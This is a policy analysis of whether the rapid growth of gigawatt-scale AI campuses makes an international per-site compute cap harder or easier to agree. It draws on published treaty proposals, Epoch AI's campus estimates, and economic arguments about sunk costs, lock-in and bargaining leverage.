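# Whether the growth of AI campuses makes an international facility cap harder or easier to agree

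## What would a facility cap limit, and what makes states agree to one?

An AI campus is one or more neighbouring data center buildings that a company runs as a single site and fills mainly with AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. The largest campuses of late 2026 draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A facility cap would be an agreed limit on the computing capacity or power of any single site. The idea is part of a wider literature on international agreements to slow or halt the most advanced AI development, much of it by researchers who fear that people will lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. As of early October 2026, no government appears to have adopted a facility cap or opened formal talks on one, so the cap figures in circulation all come from proposals.

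Those numbers come in two similar-looking units. A FLOP is one calculation, and a total in FLOP counts the calculations used to train a model. FLOP/s, or calculations per second, measures a machine's speed. Analysts usually use Nvidia's H100 chip, which does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, as the reference for speed, and they convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare sites.

### Why the chips sit together

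Developers train a large model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. One chip would take far too long, so they split the training data among groups of chips. Each group works out how the weights should change, and then all the groups pool their results so that they start the next step with the same weights. The biggest models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so chips have to pass partial results back and forth within every step. Short, fast cables reduce the time chips spend idle waiting for data, which is the main technical reason to put tens of thousands of chips in one place.

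In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), Aguirre writes that training large models requires very fast connections between chips, "at least currently". The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a list of the largest AI data centers, notes that bigger single sites help developers train more capable models.

The amount of computation a site can put into a training run is its speed, times the share of that speed the chips deliver in practice, times the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a 30 percent share and a run of about 100 days, so a site of 10^19 FLOP/s would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in one run, and a site of 10^20 FLOP/s ten times that. The largest training run when Epoch wrote was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger site could repeat it in a little over six months, while the smaller one would need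 more than five years.

A facility cap makes large models slow to train, perhaps too slow to be worth starting, but it does not forbid any particular model.

A facility cap limits the size of each site, while a limit on training runs restricts the computation used in any one run. Under a ceiling of, say, 10^27 FLOP per run, a company could own a gigawatt campus and use it to answer customers' questions or train hundreds of smaller models, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Under a facility cap they would only have to know how big the site is, but the rule would bar the gigawatt campus even if its owner never trained anything there. A facility cap also doesn't limit a country's total computing power, so a state could build a hundred permitted sites instead of one forbidden one, whereas a limit on the total would let a government put its whole allowance into one enormous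 site.

If developers can spread one training run over several sites, they can get around a facility cap by linking several capped sites with a good network. Epoch's article examines the prospect of such a run, which would use 10 gigawatts and about 3.7 million chips. Anyone drafting a cap would need a rule for when separate buildings count as one site. One of the triggers Aguirre proposes in a related context could help. It refers to a cluster with high-speed interconnections, so it depends on how the chips are connected rather than on the site's physical boundary.

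### The published numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four name a threshold. One, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, limits only training runs, at 10^25 FLOP. The other three also use a measure of computing speed or chip numbers that readers could mistake for a facility cap.

The proposal closest to a real facility cap is in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s for the plan, with licensing from 10^17. They classify the ceiling as a limit on processing speed, which is not quite the same as a limit on a site. If it applies to each facility separately, it is a severe facility cap.

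Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the computing rate of an AI model's outputs, which he defines as the computation behind the next output divided by the time it takes. He describes the aim as a rate limit on what one AI system can do, where a system may include several connected models. A campus that ran many separate systems could therefore exceed 10^20 FLOP/s in total without any of them breaking the rule. His lower threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s, covers hardware as well as models. Developers would report models that run above it, and linked clusters of that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", an authority that receives data on the chips' use and can refuse them further work. A large site could stay large as long as it kept getting permission. Aguirre also describes a device that could enforce a true size limit, a list built into each chip of the other chips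 it may connect to.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest hardware threshold of the proposals here. It would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities, but would let monitored facilities hold any number. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP up to that limit. The hardware threshold supports the training ban, since 16 H100s running at 30 percent of peak performance would need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In one respect the plan conflicts with a facility cap, because it would gather the world's AI chips where inspectors can watch them, while a cap on size gives owners a reason to spread them out.

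Dividing a cap in FLOP/s by 10^15 gives the number of H100-equivalent chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt each.

| Proposal | Threshold | What it governs | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips outside monitored facilities | 16 | 16 kilowatts |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | Licensing | 100 | 0.1 MW |
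| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting and remote permission | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | Strict ceiling on speed | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s | Strict ceiling on one AI system's speed | 100,000 | 100 MW |

Even the highest of these, read as a limit on a site, is about a tenth of the power of the largest campuses.

The power column applies only to H100s. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and a B200 draws far less than ten times the power of an H100. A cap in FLOP/s therefore applies to physically smaller sites with each generation of chips, whereas a cap in megawatts lets a site's computing capacity keep rising on the same grid connection. Estimates of FLOP/s per chip also differ. Epoch's figures for the 10-gigawatt example imply about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s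 per chip of the B200's generation, half of what Aguirre's comparison implies. Chips do more calculations per second in lower-precision number formats, so a treaty in FLOP/s would also have to specify the format.

### Above, at or below the sites that exist

A cap higher than any existing site affects only owners' plans. A cap at the size of the largest site stops the leader from building a larger one and lets everyone else catch up. A standstill is stricter because it stops all countries from building new sites or expanding existing ones, though existing sites can keep running.

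Once operating sites exceed the cap, the parties have to decide what happens to those sites. They can agree to a rollback, which requires the sites to shrink or close, or to grandfathering, which exempts anything built before the rule took effect.

Suppose that one state has three campuses of a gigawatt each and its rival's largest is 300 megawatts. With a cap of 500 megawatts and a rollback, the first state gives up half of each campus and the second gives up nothing it has. If the parties grandfather the big campuses instead, the first state keeps three sites that the second may never match. With a cap at one gigawatt, the first must stop while the second can more than triple its largest site. The same word, "cap", covers all three bargains, but the first state has the grievance under the rollback and the one-gigawatt cap, and the second has it under grandfathering. (A rollback is also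 somewhat milder here than it would be under a national limit. The owner of an oversized campus can move the surplus chips to another site, and loses mainly the buildings and the grid connection.)

Growth changes which of these bargains a given limit represents. In September 2024 the largest site on Epoch AI's list had 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 10^20 FLOP/s, so a site limit at that figure would have matched the record. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, and the same limit would have required the largest site to cut its capacity by two-thirds. Epoch finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

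Negotiation also takes time. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, and the EU is a single bloc with a working legislature. Seven-month doublings will probably not last that long, but if drafters set a cap at the current record, just two doublings, in a little over a year, would put the largest site at four times the cap.

### What states weigh

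Whether states accept any version of a cap depends on five things. These are what each state would give up, how the cap would change their relative positions, how many states must consent, whether they trust the checks, and whether they have support at home. Scher and colleagues encounter all five in defending their own, much broader agreement, and are fairly frank about them.

They concede that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and would give up some useful AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a rough idea of what a milder rule would cost, estimating that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. Carnegie modelled slow permits and grid connections, not treaties, but a standstill would also delay a half-built site, and for longer. If a year's delay costs a twentieth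 of the site's value, a rule that prevents it from ever opening costs many times as much. The most familiar argument that growth makes a cap harder to agree is that each new campus adds to what owners and their governments would lose. But a cap set above the level of existing sites would leave finished campuses alone, and after a downturn in AI investment many sites might be worth so little that their owners would hardly fight for them.

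Concern about relative position can prevent a deal even when complying would be easy for both sides. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government that thinks its companies are ahead has little reason to agree to a freeze, and one that is behind will suspect that the freeze is meant to keep it there. Campuses make agreement harder where they widen the gap, or where a government comes to treat the company that builds them as its national champion. How much this matters depends on what the parties think they are racing for. Aguirre argues that they could come to see the race as one that nobody can win, as he says the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear war. A lead would then be worth much less. But the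 governments would have to believe this, and investment in billion-dollar campuses suggests that the companies' backers don't.

The strongest point in favor of a cap seems to be that few governments would need to consent, though two would hardly be enough. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) said that only a few major data centers were powerful enough for advanced AI development, and building at gigawatt scale might keep the number of host countries small. Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as indispensable, but they expect that a deal between those two without global enforcement would only hand the lead to the next closest developer, probably within a couple of years. Each additional country that hosts a large campus is another government to persuade. Aguirre is more optimistic, claiming that checking a limit needs the cooperation of only a handful of large companies,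 but this claim rests on the small number of firms that design and make the chips, so it would hold just as well if the campuses were small.

Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust each other and will want to check compliance themselves, so confidence in verification matters more here than in most treaties. The growth of AI campuses should make checking easier, since a gigawatt campus is hard to hide and a facility cap requires verifying little beyond a site's size. How much it helps depends on the level of the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls, so a cap of one gigawatt would be much easier to police than one of 10 megawatts.

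Of the conditions for an agreement, advocates are most pessimistic about domestic support. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, though they see potential allies among people who do not fear runaway AI but worry about mass unemployment or instability between the great powers. Campuses create support for expansion by bringing construction work and investors with a stake in it, but they also give opponents something concrete to object to. Aguirre thinks a widespread wish to stop will most likely require either an intense public education campaign or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster", and he hopes for the campaign.

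## How large are the biggest campuses, and how many would a cap catch?

The most detailed public figures on AI campuses come from Epoch AI, which ranks them by IT power, the electrical power available to a site's computing hardware. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW. New Carlisle is an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves the AI developer Anthropic. Colossus 2, the Memphis campus of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, had about 824 MW. By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

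The table compares the five largest campuses at the end of November with two large Chinese ones, Huawei's Horinger and Alibaba's Zhangbei. The Zhangbei figures date from September and come from Globaia (2026), a website that republished Epoch's dataset.

| Site | Chip owner | Country | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
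| New Carlisle | Amazon | United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | United States | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | United States | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | China | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

### Power and computing capacity rank the sites differently

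New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. Colossus 2 would exceed a cap of either 1 GW or one million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle would exceed only the power cap and Stargate Abilene only the computing cap, so the choice of unit would determine whether Amazon or Oracle had to shrink a campus.

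The difference can be larger among smaller sites. In the data Globaia republished, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, and Meta's in Gallatin, Tennessee, each have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Google's older chips need 237 MW to supply that much computing power, while Meta's newer chips need 87 MW, so a cap of 100 MW would catch only Google's campus.

Drafters who set the cap in megawatts would still have to decide whether to count cooling. Epoch AI estimates total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Stargate Abilene's 824 MW of IT power would come to about 990 MW at the lower ratio, just under a gigawatt, or about 1,150 MW at the higher one.

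A cap set in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s has a similar problem, because chips run roughly half as fast in 16-bit numbers as in 8-bit ones. Epoch rates chips by their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10^15 calculations per second, twice the figure that analysts usually use for conversion. Horinger does 1.6 × 10^20 calculations per second on the 8-bit measure, so a site limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would catch it if the limit were set in 8-bit numbers but would probably miss it in 16-bit ones.

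### How Epoch arrives at its figures

Few owners publish the size of their campuses, so estimates rest mostly on satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that owners usually have to put cooling units outside the building or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers count the units and their fans, then use a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. They divide that by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting, to get IT power. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

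If an owner discloses the number and type of chips, Epoch AI can multiply the number by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for other equipment. It trusts this method more but can seldom use it. Usually it infers the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, then calculates how many the site can power. An estimate in H100-equivalents therefore usually involves one more guess than an estimate in megawatts.

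Epoch AI reports that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, the range is about 740 to 1,450 MW. Within this margin of error, the number of campuses above 1 GW could be anywhere from zero to three. The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

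### Growth and build times

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten record-holders, so its researchers tested how much data errors could affect it by randomly altering the figures and refitting the trend 1,000 times. Most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

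The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips account for the difference. Dividing one growth rate by the other suggests that record sites get about 40 percent more computing capacity from each megawatt every year. If that continued, a campus held at 1 GW could still double its computing capacity in about two years by replacing its chips.

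The largest projects that Epoch AI tracks are Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, Oracle's Stargate New Mexico at 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 MW, all in 2028, and Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW in 2027. These projects are well short of the trend in power. If power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, the largest campus would reach about 4 GW by the time Fairwater Wisconsin is complete. The plans are closer to the trend in computing capacity. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expected capacity to return to trend as Meta's Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, opened with more than three million H100-equivalents each.

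Figures for later years are guesswork. An older Epoch AI extrapolation, based on data up to 2025, estimated that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW. Reaching that size would take two more doublings after Fairwater Wisconsin, and none of the five largest projects comes near it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that several big US sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total facility power. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction and usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Colossus 2 was the fastest, at a projected 12 months. On the June schedule, it took about 16 months to go from the first construction entry to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei took 20 months to open its first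 building at Horinger and 34 to reach 170 MW. Three years of talks would outlast the construction of most of these sites.

Some campuses are running late, though. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to pass a gigawatt of facility power in May 2026, but in November 2026 it had 676 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW with cooling. Fairwater Wisconsin's completion has moved from September 2027 to the spring of 2028. The forecast for the size of Colossus 2 was closer. It was expected to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and had an estimated 1.475 million at the end of November. Projections for 2028 probably give a fair idea of how big the sites will be, but some sites are likely to open late.

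### China and the Gulf

China's known sites are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Inner Mongolia campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028. Horinger has about 14 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but less than 6 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's Ascend chips do much less computing per watt. A cap in megawatts would therefore limit Chinese campuses to less computing capacity than American ones.

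Zhangbei shows that H100-equivalent estimates can be unreliable. In June Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the estimate in Globaia's copy of the data had fallen by three-quarters, to 32,000. The later figure was based on 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips, a slower model made for the Chinese market that counts as about 15 percent of an H100. Estimates that change this much in three months are a poor basis for deciding who complies with a treaty.

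China may soon have a much larger campus. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites unnamed people familiar with the project, who describe a site of roughly a gigawatt in Ulanqab for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. If its chips are no better than those projected for Horinger, a gigawatt would provide about 400,000 H100-equivalents, so a 500 MW cap would catch the finished site but a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents would not.

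The only Gulf campus on the June list is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Epoch AI projected that it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million by January 2028, about 14 times what Horinger is likely to have by then. No campus in the world had as many as two million in November 2026.

### Sites above each cap

The number of sites depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, if they share a chip owner or an operator, even if they aren't on the same network. It lists Oracle's Stargate Abilene and the Crusoe Abilene Expansion, where Microsoft owns the chips, as two sites. If a treaty treated them as one, the combined campus would have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, according to the June projections.

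Judging by Epoch AI's power rankings, probably only five campuses were above 500 MW at the end of November 2026. The smallest of the five had 636 MW. A few days earlier, when its estimate for Prometheus was lower, Epoch AI had ranked DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia fifth with 473 MW.

The remaining counts use the June list, which covers 56 sites but gives only their H100-equivalents, so these must be converted to megawatts. Nvidia's recent chips provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a site with more than 120,000 should draw about 100 MW or more. Sites with older chips reach 100 MW with fewer H100-equivalents. Hyperion's projected figures for 2028 imply about 2,300 per megawatt. Even at that ratio, five projects that are not among the largest by power would each draw at least 600 MW: the Cedar Rapids campus, Google's Goodnight and Fort Wayne, Crusoe Abilene Expansion and Stargate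 UAE.

| Cap on IT power | Date | Sites above the cap | Chip owners | Host countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | November 2026 | About 30 | At least 10 | 3 (United States, China, Malaysia) |
| 100 MW | 2028 | More than 40 | At least 12 | 5 (also Portugal and the UAE) |
| 500 MW | November 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1 (United States) |
| 500 MW | 2028 | About 13 | At least 7 | 2 (United States, UAE) |
| 1 GW | November 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 (United States) |
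| 1 GW | 2028 | At least 5 | At least 5 | 1, or 2 if Stargate UAE passes 1 GW |

The 2028 counts exclude DeepSeek's site. If it opened at full size, China would join the countries hosting campuses above 500 MW, and perhaps those hosting campuses above 1 GW.

Waiting changes the effect of a cap most clearly when the cap is just above today's record. A 1.25 GW cap today would not force any operating campus to shrink. SpaceXAI would face a standstill at Colossus 2, and everyone else could keep growing up to the limit. If companies finish the campuses they have started, at least five will exceed 1.25 GW by the end of 2028, and the same cap would then be a rollback for Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI.

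A 1 GW cap would already require a very small cut in existing capacity. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle together exceed it by about 280 MW, less than 2 percent of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI now covers. By 2028 the five largest campuses would exceed it by about 4.1 GW. Owners would have to give up a few buildings' worth of chips if the cap were signed in late 2026, but about 14 times as much power if the same text were signed two years later.

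A 500 MW cap would require five campuses, all in the United States, to cut a total of about 1.9 GW, some 12 percent of the power at those 99 sites. Horinger would still be under the limit in 2028, which matters for bargaining between the United States and China. A 450 MW cap would also catch Nusajaya, in Malaysia. At 100 MW, the rollback would already affect three countries and most of the large American technology companies.

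### What the counts leave out

The sites in Epoch AI's database hold a minority of the world's AI chips, though the share has grown as the researchers have added sites. Epoch AI estimated the share at about 15 percent in November 2025, when the database covered 13 American sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten also give 15 percent. By March 2026 it was 26 percent. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from December 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

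The missing chips probably matter little for a cap of 1 GW, because the researchers looked for the largest sites first. Epoch AI thinks there are unlikely to be many sites larger than those it has found, though it may have missed a large one outside the United States. The missing chips matter a lot for a cap of 100 MW. Epoch AI says sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and it mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The database has also grown from 56 sites to 99 since the June list, so the real count above 100 MW is probably higher than 30.

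Epoch includes a planned campus only after construction has started, so the counts for 2028 are also incomplete. In Globaia's copy of the data, total IT power rises from 13 GW in September 2026 to about 34 GW in mid-2028 and then almost stops growing, which reflects that rule more than companies' plans. Some owners can build a campus in little more than a year, so campuses started in 2027 could be running before the end of 2028.

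Epoch AI's coverage is thinnest outside the United States. It accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate, but many foreign authorities do not publish permits online. Chinese operators also often put their substations inside buildings, out of view of satellites. Epoch AI's older data on supercomputers found that China owned about 15 percent of the computing power. The count of 30 includes only two Chinese sites above 100 MW, and the true number is probably higher.

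## Does the money already spent make a cap harder to accept?

By the time governments could agree on a facility cap, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on each of the largest campuses. That money is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not the owner accepts a cap, so by itself it is no reason to accept or refuse one. An owner who refused a cap to protect that money would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing a project because of what has already been put into it.

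A finished campus has an operating surplus, the amount it earns above its running costs, and its owner would lose that surplus if a cap forced the site to close. A company that has not yet built would lose only the profit it hoped for, and would still have the money it planned to spend.

### What an owner loses at each stage

Suppose a campus costs $40 billion to build and would then earn $12 billion a year above its running costs for five years, or $60 billion in all without discounting later earnings. If a cap stops the project before work begins, the owner loses the $60 billion in earnings but keeps the $40 billion, so it is $20 billion worse off. If the cap closes the campus on the day it opens, the owner loses the same earnings but can no longer save the $40 billion, so it is $60 billion worse off.

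The two losses differ by $40 billion, exactly the amount spent, which is probably why people confuse the sunk cost with the surplus. But if the finished campus earned only $3 billion a year, closing it would cost the owner $15 billion, even though building it had still cost $40 billion. An owner who demanded $40 billion for that site would be asking the public to pay for a bad investment.

The example is about the right size for a campus with a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost at $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, or about $35 billion per gigawatt of IT power at a big cloud company's site. Its estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, $6.4 billion for 170 MW, works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. The best public source on earnings is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment study that put a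 price on a year's delay. It estimates that a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate a gigawatt would bring in about $24 billion a year, so a surplus of $12 billion leaves a wide margin for running costs and falling prices. The study acknowledges that its model rests on many assumptions. The model is also sensitive to demand, with 5 percent more revenue adding about 8.5 percent to a site's value.

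The owner's loss also depends on the order of its spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and that chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost. The table assumes the owner spends $10 billion on buildings, power and cooling, then $30 billion on chips and servers.

| Stage | Already spent | Still to spend | Still to earn | Owner's loss if it must stop |
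|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | $0 | $40bn | $60bn | $20bn |
| Buildings ready, no chips | $10bn | $30bn | $60bn | $30bn |
| Opening day | $40bn | $0 | $60bn | $60bn |
| After three years | $40bn | $0 | $24bn | $24bn |
| After five years, chips due for replacement | $40bn | $30bn | $60bn | $30bn |

These figures count one set of chips at a time and assume that the owner can't sell the chips or use them elsewhere. Most of the owner's potential loss builds up in the last months of construction, when the chips are installed. It then shrinks every year until the owner has to decide whether to buy new chips. Refusing permission for them at that point would cost the owner half as much as closing the site on opening day. The loss from closing a bridge or a dam would stay nearly the same for decades.

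Large campuses also open in stages. Epoch AI estimates that the capital in use at Horinger rose from $1.6 billion in June 2025, when one building was running, to $3.3 billion in May 2026 and $6.4 billion in August, and it projects $13.3 billion for early 2028. If a rule stopped construction there today, the finished buildings would keep earning money. A rollback becomes more expensive each time a building opens, because each one adds another surplus that would be lost.

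The sunk-cost fallacy may still have some influence. An executive who promised investors a gigawatt, or a minister who opened the campus, has a reputation to protect, and the $40 billion already spent sounds impressive in a speech. But a government could help them save face fairly easily, while owners with $60 billion to lose have a good reason to lobby against a cap.

### Who else has something to lose

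If the owner in the example had borrowed $30 billion, closure on opening day could cost the lender up to $30 billion and the owner the rest of the $60 billion loss. Borrowing doesn't increase the total loss, but it gives a bank or bond fund a reason to object too. Debt also makes half-built sites vulnerable to delays, because borrowers often have to secure the money in advance and pay interest before anything is running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a delay can force the parties to renegotiate or abandon a deal.

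Chip suppliers, by contrast, have collected their share by the time a campus opens, perhaps $30 billion of the $40 billion, so closing it costs them only the replacement orders. A standstill would hurt them far more, because their income depends on the next campus. The same goes for construction companies and their workers.

Electricity customers also acquire a stake in keeping the campuses running. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in mid-2025 that if demand from AI data centers fell short, the remaining customers would have to pay for the power plants and lines that utilities had built for those centers. A cap that forced a campus to shrink would have the same effect wherever a utility had built for it. Even a regulator who disliked the campus from the start might defend it to protect customers from those costs.

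Local economies have the most visible interest in data centers. The Atlantic Council credits Virginia's data centers, the largest concentration in the world, with an estimated 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of the state's annual output. Most of that has little to do with the largest AI campuses, none of which is in Virginia, and a facility cap would affect almost none of it. States also give back part of their gains through tax incentives, which in the Carnegie model are typically worth $338 million over the life of a 100 MW site.

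Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI data centers could pass $300 billion by the end of 2025, about 1 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.8 percent for the Apollo program at its peak. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, about 2 percent of GDP. The two figures don't cover quite the same spending, but a government that agreed to a standstill would give up a noticeable part of the country's investment.

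It is harder to show whether this weight turns into political power, because lobbyists have had no facility cap to campaign against. The nearest test came in mid-2025, when a bill backed by the Trump administration included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so at least one senator from every state, including Virginia, voted against sparing AI companies a patchwork of state rules. The vote was about who should regulate AI, though, and many senators may have been defending their states' powers. It does show that huge AI investment did not by itself win votes in Congress, but it is weak evidence of how senators would vote on closing a campus that employed their constituents.

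### Path dependence and lock-in

The argument so far applies to each campus separately. According to theories of path dependence, each step in one direction can also make the next step easier and turning back harder.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the early draws largely settle it, and by the end one more ball makes almost no difference. If AI campuses spread this way, a modest cap adopted early could redirect the industry, while a much stricter one ten years later might fail.

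Four conditions produce this pattern, according to Pierson, who takes them from the economist Brian Arthur. AI campuses meet each to some degree. Set-up costs are large, so owners have reason to keep using a site they have already connected to the grid. Builders learn, so the third gigawatt campus should go up faster than the first. Campuses also need investment in substations and power plants, which then make it cheaper to add another building. And people act on what they expect others to do, so a utility that expects very large campuses will plan its network around them.

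Expectations could also make a cap easier to accept. Pierson discusses an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that investors look ahead and so rarely get stuck on a path they could have seen was worse. He replies that foresight is much weaker in politics, because politicians have short time horizons, and that political institutions usually favor the status quo. But campus owners are investors, so the objection should apply to them. A company that believed in 2026 that a 500 MW limit would apply from 2028 would probably build two 500 MW sites and never have a gigawatt campus to defend. A cap that governments announced early and credibly would therefore meet less resistance when it took effect, but investors have little reason to believe in a cap that governments are only talking about.

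Status quo bias would also help keep a cap in place once it existed. Inspectors and licensing staff would have jobs that depended on it, and companies would have arranged their sites to fit it.

The best-known application to physical infrastructure is *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000), which explains why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels when alternatives existed. Unruh argues that technology and institutions develop together. As the car spread in the United States, so did suppliers of glass and rubber, mechanics' schools, unions and motorists' clubs. These groups came to depend on driving, and many of them pressed the government for roads. The road lobby also included the Portland Cement Association, the American Automobile Association and the National Paving Brick Association.

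AI campuses are gaining allies in a similar way, though over a few years instead of several decades. One reason to expect a weaker lock-in than the one Unruh describes is how often the equipment is replaced. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, connects the strength of carbon lock-in to large capital costs and long infrastructure lifetimes, and campuses share only the large costs. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, while the buildings, power and cooling have an assumed useful life of 15 years. So the most expensive part of a campus is replaced about once every US presidential term.

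The other reason is that most of the allies depend on AI computing but have no stake in the size of any one site. Nvidia earns as much from ten 100 MW campuses as from one 1 GW campus, and electricians can work at either. Unruh's paving-brick makers would have had little reason to resist a rule that limited the width of each road but not the number of roads. This gives a facility cap an advantage over a limit on a country's total computing power, unless the cap comes with a standstill on all new sites.

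Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent. In a later article, Unruh (2002) argues that escaping it may require a force from outside the system. For AI campuses, that force could be, for example, a collapse in earnings or a disaster that turns the public against them.

### Leverage after the concrete has set

A theory from the study of multinational companies predicts almost the opposite of lock-in. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, trace it to a 1971 book by the economist Raymond Vernon. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk a mine or built a refinery, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original deal goes out of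 date.

In the $40 billion example, the owner expects, before construction, to make a profit of $20 billion over five years, so it would drop the project if a new charge exceeded $4 billion a year. After opening, it would do better to keep running under any charge below $12 billion a year. A government could therefore impose inspections, reporting duties or special taxes on finished campuses that would have deterred the investment if companies had expected them.

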